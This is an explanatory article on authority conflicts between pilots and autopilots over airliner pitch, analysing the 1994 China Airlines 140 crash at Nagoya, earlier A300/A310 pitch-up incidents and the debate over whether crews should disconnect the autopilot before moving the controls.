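# Conflicts of authority between pilots and autopilots in airliner accidents

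## How pilot and autopilot share control of an airliner's pitch

Both the pilots and the autopilot can control an airliner's pitch, the angle of its nose above or below the horizon. The pilots use a control column or sidestick, and the autopilot uses motors that move the same surfaces at the tail. Usually only one controls pitch at a time, but occasionally both do, in opposite directions. Before China Airlines flight 140 crashed at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, for example, the first officer pushed the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up. Such accidents raise the design questions of which controller should prevail and how the crew should find out about the conflict. Most of the proposed answers depend on how tails, engines and flight computers work.

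### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Most airliners have a small horizontal wing at the tail called the stabilizer, with a hinged surface called the elevator along its rear edge. Pushing the control column forward lowers the elevator, which lifts the tail and drops the nose. The elevator responds within a second or so, and both pilot and autopilot use it for moment-to-moment control. A screw jack can also move the whole stabilizer, but more slowly.

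The stabilizer moves more slowly than the elevators but has a stronger effect on pitch. On the Airbus A300-600, the type that crashed at Nagoya, the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, according to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). One degree of stabilizer movement therefore has considerably more effect than one degree of elevator movement.

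Pilots use the stabilizer for trim. When an aircraft slows down, the pilot may need to pull steadily on the column to keep the nose where it was. The pilot can remove that force by moving the stabilizer. Automatic trim does the same job for the autopilot. When the elevator stays deflected, a computer moves the stabilizer to produce the same pitching effect until the elevator can return to near neutral, where its full travel is available again in both directions. Without trim, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains, the aircraft's pitch can change abruptly when an autopilot that has been holding a sustained pitch command disconnects.

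This arrangement works well as long as only the autopilot is moving the elevator. On the A300-600 of the early 1990s, if the pilot held the column forward while the autopilot was commanding a climb, the elevator followed the pilot, but the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer nose-up for as long as the aircraft stayed off the commanded path. At first the elevator and stabilizer roughly cancelled each other, so the flight path showed little sign of the conflict. The pilot had to push the column harder and harder, and by then the aircraft was out of trim.

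The A300-600 crew could see the stabilizer's movement on two position indicators and two striped trim wheels, all on the pedestal between the seats. A warning also sounded when a pilot trimmed continuously with the electric switch, but it stayed silent while the autopilot was engaged.

### The balance of pitching moments

How much stabilizer can the elevator hold off? In steady flight the turning effects, or moments, about the aircraft's centre of gravity add up to zero. Counting nose-up moments as positive:

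C₀ − aα + bs − ce + T = 0

α is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; s is the stabilizer setting in degrees nose-up; and e is the elevator deflection in degrees nose-down. The constants a, b and c give the moment produced by one degree of each. T is the moment from the engines, and C₀ includes whatever else does not vary with the angles. The angle-of-attack term is negative because a stable aircraft tends to lower its nose when α rises.

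The engine term, T, is positive on most airliners because the engines hang under the wing, so their thrust acts below the centre of gravity and pushes the nose up. Each term in the equation is a moment divided by the pressure of the oncoming air (and by fixed dimensions of the aircraft), which keeps a, b and c roughly constant as speed changes. But for a given thrust, T is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so power raises the nose most strongly when the aircraft is slow.

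Solving for the elevator needed gives:

e = (C₀ − aα + bs + T) / c

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any particular aircraft. Let a = 0.02, b = 0.04, c = 0.02 and C₀ = −0.14, and let the elevator reach its nose-down stop at 15°. The pilot wants to hold an angle of attack of 5°.

| Situation | Stabilizer, nose-up | T | Nose-down elevator needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trim on the approach | 5° | 0.04 | 0° |
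| Go-around power, stabilizer unmoved | 5° | 0.14 | 5° |
| Stabilizer run nose-up, approach power | 11° | 0.04 | 12° |
| Stabilizer run nose-up, go-around power | 11° | 0.14 | 17° |
| The same, with speed down by a fifth | 11° | 0.22 | 21° |

Each degree of stabilizer trim takes two degrees of elevator to offset, so six degrees of trim use up 12 of the 15 available. The elevator can easily counter full power when the aircraft is in trim, but it runs out of travel when the aircraft is out of trim. Even with the column on its forward stop, the nose then rises until the angle of attack is large enough to restore the balance, which is 7° in the fourth row and 11° in the last. The higher angle of attack adds drag, and both the drag and the climb reduce speed, which makes T larger again. These calculations also leave out the momentum of the rotation, which carries the nose of a real aircraft even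 higher.

An Airbus A310 approaching Paris Orly on 24 September 1994 went through a similar sequence with its autopilot off. According to the French investigators' preliminary account, reproduced by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, a pilot trimmed the stabilizer from 4.4° to 12.7° nose-up in about ten seconds while the elevators went from 3.7° to 14.7° nose-down. The thrust levers moved forward at the same time. Pitch rose from 6° to 59° and the aircraft stalled, but the crew recovered it. This suggests that the danger lies in combining nose-up stabilizer, nose-down elevators and added thrust, whether the pilot or the autopilot makes those inputs.

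### Autopilot, modes and the mode display

The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The flight director only draws cues on the pilot's display showing which way to steer, and the pilot may follow them by hand. Autothrust, called autothrottle on many types, sets engine power. These three functions share computers and targets, and the Federal Aviation Administration groups them as the flight guidance system.

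At any moment, each function follows an active mode, a rule such as "hold this altitude" or "follow the radio beam down to the runway". Other modes can be armed, meaning that they will take over once some condition is met. Pilots select most modes with buttons on a panel below the windscreen, but some mode changes happen automatically. In a mode reversion, the system returns to an earlier or default mode without a request from the crew because it cannot continue in the current one. The US guidance recommends that an autopilot engage in the mode the flight director is already using, or a compatible one, so a pilot who switches it on for help gets whatever was selected before.

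The crew relies on the mode display to tell which modes are active. On the A300-600, it is a row of short labels at the top of each pilot's main flight display. Under US rules, the position of a selector switch is not an acceptable substitute. The Federal Aviation Administration concedes that the display has sometimes been too unclear, or not compelling enough, to alert a busy crew to a mode change. It can also mislead the crew. On the A300-600, choosing a new vertical mode during a go-around removed "GO AROUND" from the display, but the go-around function did not fully disengage until the pilot also chose a new lateral mode. The operating manual did not explain this.

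Go-around mode is for abandoning a landing. It raises the nose to stop the descent and then holds a safe climbing speed, while autothrust increases power. In the equation, the stabilizer, elevator and T terms all tend to change in the nose-up direction. A pilot selects the mode with a control on or near the thrust levers, where the hand already is. On the A300-600, the control was a pair of small "go levers" beneath the thrust lever knobs. These levers moved in the same direction as fingers closing around the knobs, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considered that pilots could trigger them by accident. Pilots changing between aircraft types have also confused the go-around button with the one that disconnects autothrust.

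### Disconnecting and overriding

A pilot who dislikes what the autopilot is doing can disconnect it. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section, as amended in 2006, requires a quick disconnect button for the autopilot on both control wheels and one for autothrust on the thrust levers. Any disconnection of the autopilot must trigger both a light and a sound.

The Federal Aviation Administration defines an override as crew action to prevent, oppose or alter what a function is doing without first disengaging it. To override the autopilot in pitch, a pilot pushes or pulls the control column hard enough to overpower the autopilot's motor. Many autopilots disconnect when the pilot pushes firmly; on some types, about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of force is enough outside the approach. Others let the pilot move the column but stay engaged.

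On the A300-600, the effect of a hard push or pull on the column depended on the autopilot's mode. After a 1988 modification, about 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing and go-around modes. In those two modes, a torque limiter, a kind of slipping clutch between the autopilot's motor and the elevator, gave way at roughly 20 kilograms of push or 46 of pull. The pilot then controlled the elevator for as long as the force lasted, and control returned to the autopilot on release. Airbus intended this as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. But the clutch freed only the elevator, and the stabilizer, the stronger surface, stayed under automatic trim throughout.

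### Authority and authority conflict

Authority here means the power to decide what the aircraft does and to make that decision take effect on its controls. (Engineers also use the word more narrowly, for how far a surface or motor can move.) It can be divided between the pilot and the autopilot. During an override on the A300-600, for example, the pilot had authority over the elevator and the autopilot over the stabilizer.

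Ability, as distinct from authority, is having the skill, information, strength and time to achieve a result. A pilot who has pushed the control column fully forward has full authority over the elevator but may still be unable to lower the nose. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. The captain is responsible for the flight even while a computer is flying it. Trouble is likely when authority, ability and responsibility are separated, for instance when the captain is responsible for the stabilizer but has not noticed that the autopilot or another pilot is moving it.

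According to Pizziol's *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), conflicts arise because human and machine can each decide and act, and their actions may be inconsistent. An authority conflict exists when crew and automation act on the aircraft at the same time towards incompatible goals. Simultaneous action towards the same goal is not an authority conflict. For example, a pilot could nudge the column to help the A300-600's autopilot while it was capturing the radio beam to the runway.

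In the simplest kind of conflict, the pilot and autopilot move the control surfaces in opposite directions. On 1 March 1985 the crew of an A300-600 on approach, evidently believing the autopilot was off, pushed the nose down to continue a descent that the autopilot was acting to stop at 4,200 feet. This was before the 1988 modification, and the push did not disconnect the autopilot. According to Airbus, the stabilizer ran to its nose-up stop and the elevators to their nose-down stop, leaving the nose about 10° up. The crew reduced power and the speed fell to 119 knots. When power increased again, pitch rose to 24°. This kind of conflict can occur without any malfunction, because the pilot and autopilot can each do exactly what their own goals require.

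Pilots and autothrust can also issue opposing thrust commands, and this soon leads to a conflict over pitch because engine thrust affects the pitch balance. Shortly before its pitch-up, the A310 at Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flaps by two knots, which triggered a mode reversion that the crew did not identify. Autothrust began advancing the thrust levers while the pilots were still trying to descend. Twenty seconds later, the pilots pulled the levers sharply back.

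In the remaining form, the automation blocks the pilot's command. On some autopilots, the pilot's trim switch has no effect while the autopilot is engaged. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts this design because it avoids a transient, the jolt that a sudden disconnection can cause. For safety, envelope protection also resists or blocks inputs beyond set limits of speed, attitude, load or angle of attack. To the pilot, a blocked command may feel like a broken switch. With no opposing force to push against, the pilot has less reason to suspect that another controller is involved.

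## China Airlines 140 at Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines flight 140 was an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei to Nagoya with 256 passengers and 15 crew. On the approach the first officer touched the wrong control, and 100 seconds later the aircraft hit the ground about 110 metres from the end of the runway. Seven passengers survived. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that had contributed to the crash. It ran the recorded flight data through a computer simulation of the trim system, and the simulated stabilizer moved much as the real one had, showing that the automatic trim had worked as designed.

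The first officer, who was 26 and had 1,034 hours on the type, was flying. The captain was 42 and had 1,350 hours on the type. During the descent the captain coached him at length on landing technique, then told him to fly the approach by himself, without asking for help. At 11:11:36 (UTC, nine hours behind local time) the first officer disconnected both autopilots, with the captain's agreement, to fly the rest of the approach by hand. Autothrust apparently stayed on. It was dark, but visibility was good and the crew could see the runway.

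The table shows flight data recorder values at the main points of the last 100 seconds. The recorder logs nose-up stabilizer angles as negative, so 5.3° in the table is −5.3° in its data. The elevator's nose-down stop is at about 15°, and the stabilizer's nose-up limit is at about 13°.

| Time | Event | Pressure altitude (ft) | Speed (knots) | Pitch | Elevator, nose-down | Stabilizer, nose-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
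| 11:14:05 | Go lever triggered | 1,070 | 141 | 4.0° | 0.3° | 5.3° |
| 11:14:18 | Autopilots on | 1,040 | 145 | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° |
| 11:14:37 | Stabilizer stops near its limit | 880 | 138 | 3.5° | 8.5° | 12.3° |
| 11:14:49 | Autopilots off | 700 | 129 | 5.5° | 9.9° | 12.3° |
| 11:14:57 | Automatic thrust increase | 570 | 127 | 8.6° | 9.9° | 12.3° |
| 11:15:03 | Captain takes control | about 500 | 128 | 10.6° | 14.1° | 12.3° |
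| 11:15:11 | Captain decides to go around | 600 | 135 | 21.5° | 14.1° | 12.3° |
| 11:15:25 | Stall warning | climbing | 87 | 52.2° | 11.7° | 8.1° |
| 11:15:31 | Top of the climb | 1,730 | no valid reading | 43.8° | 11.3° | 7.4° |

### The go lever

At 11:14:05 the aircraft was descending normally and in trim. The first officer had a hand on the thrust levers and triggered one of the go levers beneath them. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not tell whether he mistook it for the button that disconnects autothrust or caught it while moving the thrust levers. The flight director changed to go-around mode and autothrust began to add power. Within three seconds the engine pressure ratio, the recorder's measure of thrust, rose from about 1.1 to 1.21.

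Both autopilots were off, so there was no conflict over pitch yet. The flight director only displayed cues for a climb, which the first officer could ignore. He seems to have disconnected autothrust and pulled the thrust levers back slightly. He also pushed on the column to return to the glide path, the radio beam that slopes down to the runway, but neither correction was large enough. The aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet and stayed there for some 15 seconds, getting further above the glide path.

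Five seconds after the mode change, the captain said, "You, you triggered the go lever," and the first officer agreed that he had touched it. The captain then told him to "disengage it", which could have meant either autothrust or go-around mode. The Commission thought he most likely meant the mode, because the mode display showed "GO AROUND". The French accident investigators, whose comments the Commission printed with its report, thought he could also have meant autothrust, since he mentioned engine thrust twice more in the next half-minute. If they were right, the first officer had already done what the captain asked and had no reason to change the mode.

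### The autopilots engage

At 11:14:18 one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Neither announced it, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish who did it. The Commission thought the pilot probably meant to select landing mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the glide path. The French investigators thought the first officer most likely acted alone, without the captain's knowledge. Two seconds after the autopilots came on, the captain told the first officer to watch outside, and three seconds after that to push the nose down, which are instructions for someone flying by hand.

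The autopilots engaged in go-around mode because the flight director was already in that mode. From then on, the autopilots commanded a climb while the crew tried to descend to the glide path.

The first officer was already pushing the control column forward and had the elevators 3.5° nose-down when the autopilots came on. In go-around mode his push could not disconnect them, so he controlled the elevators while the automatic trim began to move the stabilizer nose-up. Over about 18 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3° nose-up to 6.7° by 11:14:25, 9.5° by 11:14:31 and 12.3° by 11:14:37.

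For most of that time, pushing appeared to work. The first officer also pulled the thrust levers back, which reduced the engines' nose-up moment. Pitch fell to 1.2°, the aircraft began to descend at about 11:14:26, and by 11:14:37 it was losing about 1,000 feet a minute. A captain looking out at the runway would have seen his instructions working.

The conflict also showed in other measurements. Elevator deflection increased from 3.5° to 8.5°, speed dropped from 146 knots to 138, and the angle of attack rose from about 5° to 7°. In the moment balance described earlier, nose-down elevator and low thrust were offsetting part of the stabilizer's effect, and the growing angle of attack offset the rest. All three would soon reach their limits, because the elevator had a stop, the engines were already near idle, and the wing would stall if the angle of attack kept rising.

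### What the pilots and the autopilots could detect

The autopilots had very little information about the crew. Their computers could detect that the aircraft was not following the commanded climb, and they responded by adding nose-up trim. In go-around mode, no amount of force on the column would disconnect the autopilots.

The first officer felt the column resisting him and tried to relieve the force in the usual way, with the trim switch. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the sound of the switch at 11:14:20, 11:14:34 and 11:14:39. The switch did nothing, because it could not move the stabilizer while an autopilot was engaged. According to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation agency, pressing the switch would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in landing or go-around mode.

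His use of the switch is also an ambiguous clue to what he knew. If he understood that the autopilots disabled it, he probably did not know they were on, which would suggest that the captain had engaged them. But he may have pressed it out of habit while pushing hard. The Commission left both possibilities open.

The captain could not feel the force unless his own hands were on the controls. China Airlines required captains to keep their hands and feet in position on the controls while a first officer was landing, but the investigators could not determine whether this captain had done so. The first officer did not mention difficulty pushing until 11:14:51, which was 33 seconds after the autopilots engaged. Until then, the captain's main evidence of trouble was the mode display.

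### Trying to leave go-around mode

The captain read the display. At 11:14:30 he told the first officer that he was using go-around mode and should disengage it, and at 11:14:45 that go-around mode was still engaged. The first officer answered, "Yes, sir," but the mode did not change.

To leave go-around mode completely, the crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. Selecting landing mode did not count as either. According to the operating manual, landing mode could be engaged only if go-around mode was not engaged, so nothing happened if a pilot pressed the landing-mode button, which was the natural thing to do when trying to land.

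The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission inferred that the crew had done just that. Leaving go-around mode would have disconnected the second autopilot, and the flight data recorder shows no such disconnection. The captain's apparently puzzled question about "land mode" at 11:14:58 also fits this inference. The investigators noted that switching from go-around mode back to landing mode is unusual so late in an approach, and they attributed the failure to the crew's poor understanding of the system. They also criticised the pilots' teamwork, because the first officer did not say that he couldn't change the mode and the captain did not check the display after each instruction to see whether it had changed.

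The display correctly showed the crew that "GO AROUND" mode was active. The crew also needed to know that the autopilots were moving the stabilizer against the first officer's inputs and that the stabilizer was nearly at its limit, but the display did not show either.

### The deleted trim warning

The position indicators and trim wheels between the seats did show the stabilizer moving, but they were not always in the pilots' field of view. The cockpit was also dark, and the captain was telling the first officer to look outside. Both pilots could have heard a sound wherever they were looking, but the wheels were almost silent, according to the NTSB.

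While Airbus was developing the A300-600, the aircraft had a warning called the "whooler" that sounded when the stabilizer was moving, in both automatic and manual flight. The British Civil Aviation Authority evaluated the aircraft and found that the warning sounded too much during automatic landings. In the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown, the autopilot trims at a high rate because the flaps are extended. The authority asked for the warning to sound less. Airbus responded by disabling it whenever an autopilot was in command.

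That removed the nuisance, but it also left the crew with no audible signal when an autopilot was moving the stabilizer. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that Airbus had not sufficiently studied whether to keep the warning or replace it. The Commission believed that a continuous sound would have led the crew to recognise that the aircraft's configuration was changing, or at least to suspect a fault and check the system. Nobody can confirm what two very busy pilots would have done, but the stabilizer moved for about 18 seconds and reached its final position 20 seconds before the thrust increase that began the pitch-up, so they would have had time to respond.

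### Disconnecting after the stabilizer had moved

At 11:14:49, with the aircraft at 700 feet, the first officer disconnected both autopilots and said so. A radio call from another aircraft masked the conversation just beforehand, so it is not clear whether he decided this himself.

Disconnecting the autopilot ended the authority conflict over pitch. The first officer now had sole control of the elevators, and the trim switch worked again. But the stabilizer stayed at 12.3° nose-up, because disconnecting an autopilot does not return it to its earlier position. The aircraft now needed about 10° of nose-down elevator just to keep the nose from rising quickly. If the first officer had disconnected the autopilot within a second or two of 11:14:18, the stabilizer would have been close to its original 5.3°.

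At first the column moved a little more freely, and both pitch and angle of attack decreased. A few seconds later the first officer eased his push slightly and both rose again. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The Commission did not think easing the push was decisive, because the aircraft was so far out of trim and losing speed that the angle of attack would have reached the same value sooner or later.

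The remedy was to trim nose-down. On the closely related A310 at Orly, the pilot's switch moved the stabilizer more than 8° in about ten seconds. At that rate, the Nagoya crew could have undone the 7° of unwanted trim in eight or nine seconds. Yet the voice recorder picked up no use of the switch between 11:14:39 and 11:15:11, although the switch had been working since 11:14:49. Neither pilot seems to have realised where the stabilizer was. The first officer had just tried the switch three times without effect, which may also have discouraged him from trying again, though the recording cannot show that.

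### The alpha-floor thrust increase

At 11:14:57 another automatic function, alpha floor, took effect. It protects against stalling by setting maximum thrust when the angle of attack passes a threshold, whether or not the crew has asked for that thrust. The threshold was 11.5° with the flaps in the landing position, and the aircraft passed it at 127 knots and 570 feet. The thrust levers moved forward by themselves, and the engine pressure ratio rose from about 1.0 to more than 1.5.

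This response to low speed is intended to prevent a stall, and it is sensible in an aircraft that is in trim. Here, however, the stabilizer was almost fully nose-up and the pilot had already used two-thirds of the available nose-down elevator. The remaining elevator could not counter the nose-up moment from the engines. Within a few seconds pitch had risen by 9.5°, to 18°, at the start of the pitch-up that led to the stall.

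It also left the crew with a dilemma. Reducing thrust would help lower the nose, but the aircraft was slow and within a few hundred feet of the ground. Adding thrust would restore speed but raise the nose. It would have been safe to add thrust only with nose-down trim, and the pilots had to know that the stabilizer was the problem before they could apply it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that alpha floor had reduced the crew's options for recovery and the time they had to act.

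Alpha floor also created a conflict over thrust. At 11:15:02 the first officer reported that the throttle had "latched again", referring to the label that the mode display shows when alpha floor activates. A second later the captain took control. He pushed the column fully forward and pulled the thrust levers back, which reduced the engine pressure ratio to about 1.3. The first officer twice called out "disengage", which the investigators took as a request to disconnect autothrust.

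### The climb and the stall

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought the captain still meant to land when he took over. But at about 11:15:04, some 360 feet above the ground, the aircraft stopped descending and began to climb, with the elevators almost at their limit. At 11:15:08 he asked what was the matter with it. He could now feel the force himself, and the nose was still rising although he was pushing fully forward.

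At 11:15:11 he gave up the landing, called "Go lever" and pushed the thrust levers forward. For the first time in the sequence, the crew wanted the climb that go-around mode is designed to produce. But pitch was already 21.5°, and the engine pressure ratio now rose above 1.6, adding nose-up moment to an aircraft that was still fully out of trim. The climb quickly steepened.

The captain used the trim switch at this point, but only in short presses. The stabilizer moved from 12.3° to 10.9° in about eight seconds. Short presses don't set off the whooler, so the crew still heard no trim warning. The investigators took his intermittent use of the switch as a sign that he did not know how far out of trim the aircraft was. He probably also lost the mode display when the aircraft passed 25° of pitch at 11:15:12, because above that angle the main flight displays show only attitude, speed and heading.

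The flap retraction probably added to the nose-up moment. In a normal go-around the first officer would have raised the flaps by one step, but he moved the lever further, possibly all the way to the retracted position, before bringing it partly back.

At 11:15:20 pitch was 40° and speed had fallen to 115 knots. The captain pulled the thrust levers back, which was one way to lower the nose, but only one went near idle, probably because his hand slipped off. Seven seconds later both levers were almost fully forward again. Either pilot may have pushed them there to recover speed. By then the stabilizer had reached 7.4°. Most of this later movement probably came from alpha trim, an automatic function that trims nose-down at a high angle of attack, but it came too late to prevent the stall.

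The stall warning sounded at 11:15:25. It stopped two seconds later, before the aircraft had recovered, because airspeed had fallen below 75 knots, at which speed the computer treats the angle-of-attack reading as invalid and cancels the warning. Pitch peaked at about 53°. The aircraft reached 1,730 feet at 11:15:31, then dropped its nose and fell, rolling from side to side. The first officer repeatedly called for power, and the captain pulled back on the column to stop the dive. The aircraft hit the ground at about 11:15:45, nearly level but still stalled, 56 seconds after the autopilots disengaged.

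### The captain's delay

The captain took control 58 seconds after the go lever was triggered, 45 seconds after the autopilots engaged and 26 seconds after the stabilizer stopped near its limit. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission judged this too late. He could not feel the control column, but the display kept showing go-around mode, the aircraft was not flying as he had instructed, and he had to keep correcting the first officer. The investigators thought the repeated corrections alone should have made him realize that the first officer could no longer fly the approach properly.

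They offered three explanations for his repeated instructions to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on. He may have known, but believed that the first officer had left go-around mode. Or he may have thought that a pilot could safely override the autopilots, because he had previously flown the Boeing 747. The A300-600's design could have encouraged this last belief, because it let a pilot use the column to assist the autopilot while the autopilot was capturing the beam to the runway. Under any of these explanations, pushing harder would have seemed reasonable to him.

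The operating manual warned that the autopilot would trim against a pilot who overrode it in go-around mode, but it also described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior. The investigators pointed out that a pilot who suspected a malfunction could read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting an override, and that it gave no criterion for deciding which applied.

The way the captain supervised the first officer also contributed. He had told the first officer to fly at his own discretion, but after the go-lever mistake he issued a stream of instructions and cautions. The first officer became too busy obeying them to act on his own judgement, and stress probably delayed his report that the control column was heavy. Meanwhile the captain neglected some of the monitoring pilot's duties. He did not call out the deviation from the glide path, although by 11:14:17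 the aircraft was far enough above it that he should have.

### The stated causes

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed 12 factors that caused the accident "as a chain or a combination thereof", without ranking them. Seven of them concern the crew:

- The first officer triggered the go lever by accident. The lever's design contributed.
- The crew engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was active and continued the approach.
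- The first officer kept pushing on the captain's instructions, despite the strong resistance.
- Neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or the override. The manual's unclear descriptions contributed.
- The captain misjudged the situation, took control late and did not take appropriate action.
- Both pilots were insufficiently aware of the aircraft's condition after he took over.
- They coordinated their work poorly.

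The aircraft's behavior was also a factor. The stabilizer moved against the elevators and put the aircraft out of trim, and no warning directly alerted the crew to this. Alpha floor then added thrust that was incompatible with the trim.

Investigators found ethanol in samples from both pilots' bodies. The Commission thought decomposition could have produced it, and could not determine whether either pilot had drunk alcohol before the flight. It did not list alcohol among the causes.

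Neither the crew's errors nor the aircraft's design explains the accident alone. Most of the errors could have been harmless by themselves. Pilots sometimes touch the wrong lever, and pushing the column is the normal way to descend. At Nagoya the design turned a sustained push into a growing trim error, gave almost no sign of it and left it in place after the autopilots were off. But the crew could have stopped the process at any time in the first half-minute by pressing the disconnect button, and could still have trimmed the aircraft afterwards.

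The last two factors concern a modification, prompted by earlier incidents, that would have made the autopilots disconnect when the first officer pushed on the control column. China Airlines had not yet installed it, Airbus had recommended but not required it, and the French authorities had not promptly ordered it.

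## The view that crews must disconnect the autopilot and not fight it

Airbus and the French authorities held that the China Airlines pilots should never have pushed against an engaged autopilot. On this view, a pilot who wants the aircraft to do something different should switch off the autopilot before moving the controls.

### The case for disconnecting first

Pushing against an engaged autopilot is what sets the stabilizer moving against the elevator. If the pilot disconnects first, that process cannot start.

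Disconnecting is also easy. On the A300-600, one press of the button on either control wheel switched off both autopilots in any mode and at any height. The pilot did not need to work out whether the cause was a failed computer, a wrong mode or a misread display, because the same press dealt with all of them. In their comments on the Nagoya report, printed by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the French investigators called it basic knowledge for every pilot that when an aircraft under automatic control does something unexpected, the crew must disconnect the automatic systems and fly by hand until they have made the necessary checks.

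On this view, the override is for emergencies and should not be used to adjust the flight path. If an autopilot fails and drives the elevator to its limit, the pilot must be able to overpower it at once. Airbus told crews in a June 1991 bulletin that the airworthiness authorities required the override as a safety device and that it was not part of normal operation.

An autopilot that disconnected whenever someone pushed the column could be dangerous near the ground, where pilots keep their hands on the controls and might disconnect it by accident. In an automatic landing in fog, the pilot might suddenly have to fly the aircraft before seeing the runway. When Airbus redesigned the system in 1993, it still did not allow this kind of disconnection in landing and go-around modes below 400 feet. According to the NTSB, Airbus reasoned that a pilot would need only slight inputs at that height, and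 that a pilot who did fight the autopilot should not encounter very high forces before touchdown.

The French investigators argued that a crew who had already let the aircraft get out of trim could still recognise and correct it. They said that a heavy control column and outstretched arms are signs of this on any aircraft type, and that student pilots learn in their first hours to trim such a force away. The A300-600 manual also had an emergency procedure for abnormal pitch behavior, in which the pilot grips the trim wheel, disconnects the autopilot and trims with the wheel. Turning the wheel by hand disconnects the autopilot anyway, so one movement stops the unwanted trimming and begins to reverse it.

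The case for this view is strong because it requires only one simple action, which would have prevented the Nagoya accident if either pilot had taken it early enough. But it works only if the crew know that the autopilot is on and retrim if they disconnect late. Three earlier incidents test both conditions.

### Three incidents before Nagoya

A rule about disconnecting the autopilot would have given little help to the crew of an A300-600 on 1 March 1985. They pushed against altitude-hold mode, apparently believing that the autopilot was off, and the aircraft reached 24° nose-up with the stabilizer at its stop. The recovery began when the autopilot changed mode, for a reason that Airbus's account does not give, and the automatic trim started moving the stabilizer nose-down. Pitch fell and speed rose. A few seconds later the captain took over and trimmed by hand, which disconnected the autopilot.

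The captain of an A300B4 approaching Helsinki on 9 January 1989 knew that the autopilot was on. At 860 feet he accidentally triggered the go levers, as the first officer at Nagoya did five years later. He disconnected autothrust and pulled the throttles back, but he left the autopilot engaged and held the column forward because he wanted to spare the passengers an abrupt pull-up. The automatic trim moved the stabilizer to 8° nose-up. Then the autopilot disconnected. The Finnish investigators could not tell whether the captain had disconnected it, but both pilots remained convinced that it was still engaged.

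For several seconds the aircraft flew level at about 750 feet while the captain pushed on the control column. He then decided to go around after all. At full power, pitch rose to 35.5° and speed fell to 94 knots, even with the column fully forward. The captain did not use the electric trim switch but began turning the trim wheel by hand. He told the first officer to continue turning it, and the nose came down. The recovery started at 2,250 feet and ended at 1,540 feet.

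On 11 February 1991, air traffic control at Moscow told the crew of an Interflug A310 to go around, and they selected go-around mode at 1,275 feet. The aircraft was light and climbed fast, so the pilot pushed on the column to moderate the climb. The elevators and stabilizer again moved in opposite directions, to 14° nose-down and 12° nose-up. As the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot changed to a mode in which a push on the column did disconnect it. The crew was still pushing, so the autopilot disconnected while the stabilizer was still far nose-up and the engines were at high power.

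Pitch reached 88° and speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at 4,327 feet, fell to 1,487 feet and climbed steeply again. It repeated this cycle, climbing higher each time, and reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. These figures come from the German investigation as summarised by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission; the NTSB counted three pitch-ups. Throughout, the crew believed that the autopilot was still engaged and did not recognise that the stabilizer was out of trim. They recovered after reducing thrust during the fourth descent and accidentally operating the electric trim. Nobody was hurt.

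In 1985 the pilots thought the autopilot was off when it was still on. The Helsinki and Moscow crews made the opposite mistake, which matters as much, because a crew that blames the autopilot for a rising nose has no reason to look at the stabilizer. The recoveries are also weaker evidence for basic flying technique than the French investigators suggested. Only the Helsinki crew recovered by deliberately trimming. The Moscow crew trimmed by accident, after the aircraft had climbed high enough to give them several chances, whereas the Nagoya aircraft never got above 1,730 feet.

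The rule fits part of this record well. The pilots at Helsinki and Moscow pushed the control column on purpose, to soften a manoeuvre that they found too abrupt. If they had known what the trim would do, they could have disconnected the autopilot first. The French case for better information therefore had some basis.

### The responses, by date

| Date | Incident or response |
|---|---|
| 1 March 1985 | A300-600 pitches up after the crew pushes against altitude-hold mode |
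| June 1985 | Airbus sends operators an engineering bulletin about overriding the autopilot |
| 18 March 1988 | French authorities approve the modification that lets force on the column disconnect the autopilot, except in landing and go-around modes |
| 9 January 1989 | A300B4 pitches up at Helsinki |
| May 1990 | Airbus explains to operators at a conference in Cairo how to avoid getting out of trim |
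| January 1991 | Airbus adds a caution to the A300-600 manual |
| 11 February 1991 | A310 pitches up at Moscow |
| February 1991 | Airbus adds the caution to the A310 manual, a week after the Moscow incident |
| March and June 1991 | Airbus sends telexes to operators, then a bulletin for crews |
| After Moscow | A demonstration of autopilot misuse enters the simulator course |
| 24 June 1993 | Service bulletin A300-22-6021 extends the disconnection by force to go-around mode above 400 feet |
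| 26 April 1994 | China Airlines 140 crashes at Nagoya |

The 1985 incident led to a change in the aircraft three years later. Airbus wrote that, after the change, pushing the column in altitude-hold mode no longer made the stabilizer and elevators move in opposite directions. The change did not cover go-around mode, in which the next two incidents began. Airbus relied on information and training for that mode until 1993.

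So few events cannot prove that redesign works and instruction fails. The Moscow incident is not a fair test of the caution, because the A310 manual did not yet contain it, more than two years after Helsinki. The incident shows only that the information was slow to reach crews. Nagoya is the only case in which the caution, the bulletins and the new training were all in place beforehand.

The French investigators defended the decision not to require a design change sooner. Finnish and German investigators had each attributed their incident to how the crew operated the aircraft, and neither had asked for a modification. The incidents were also unusual, in that the Helsinki captain was ill and the Moscow pilots had done all their earlier airline flying on the Ilyushin 18, with at least four people in the crew. The French authorities concluded that the manual amendments and extra training were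 adequate. They also rejected an additional alarm, arguing that too many alarms are dangerous.

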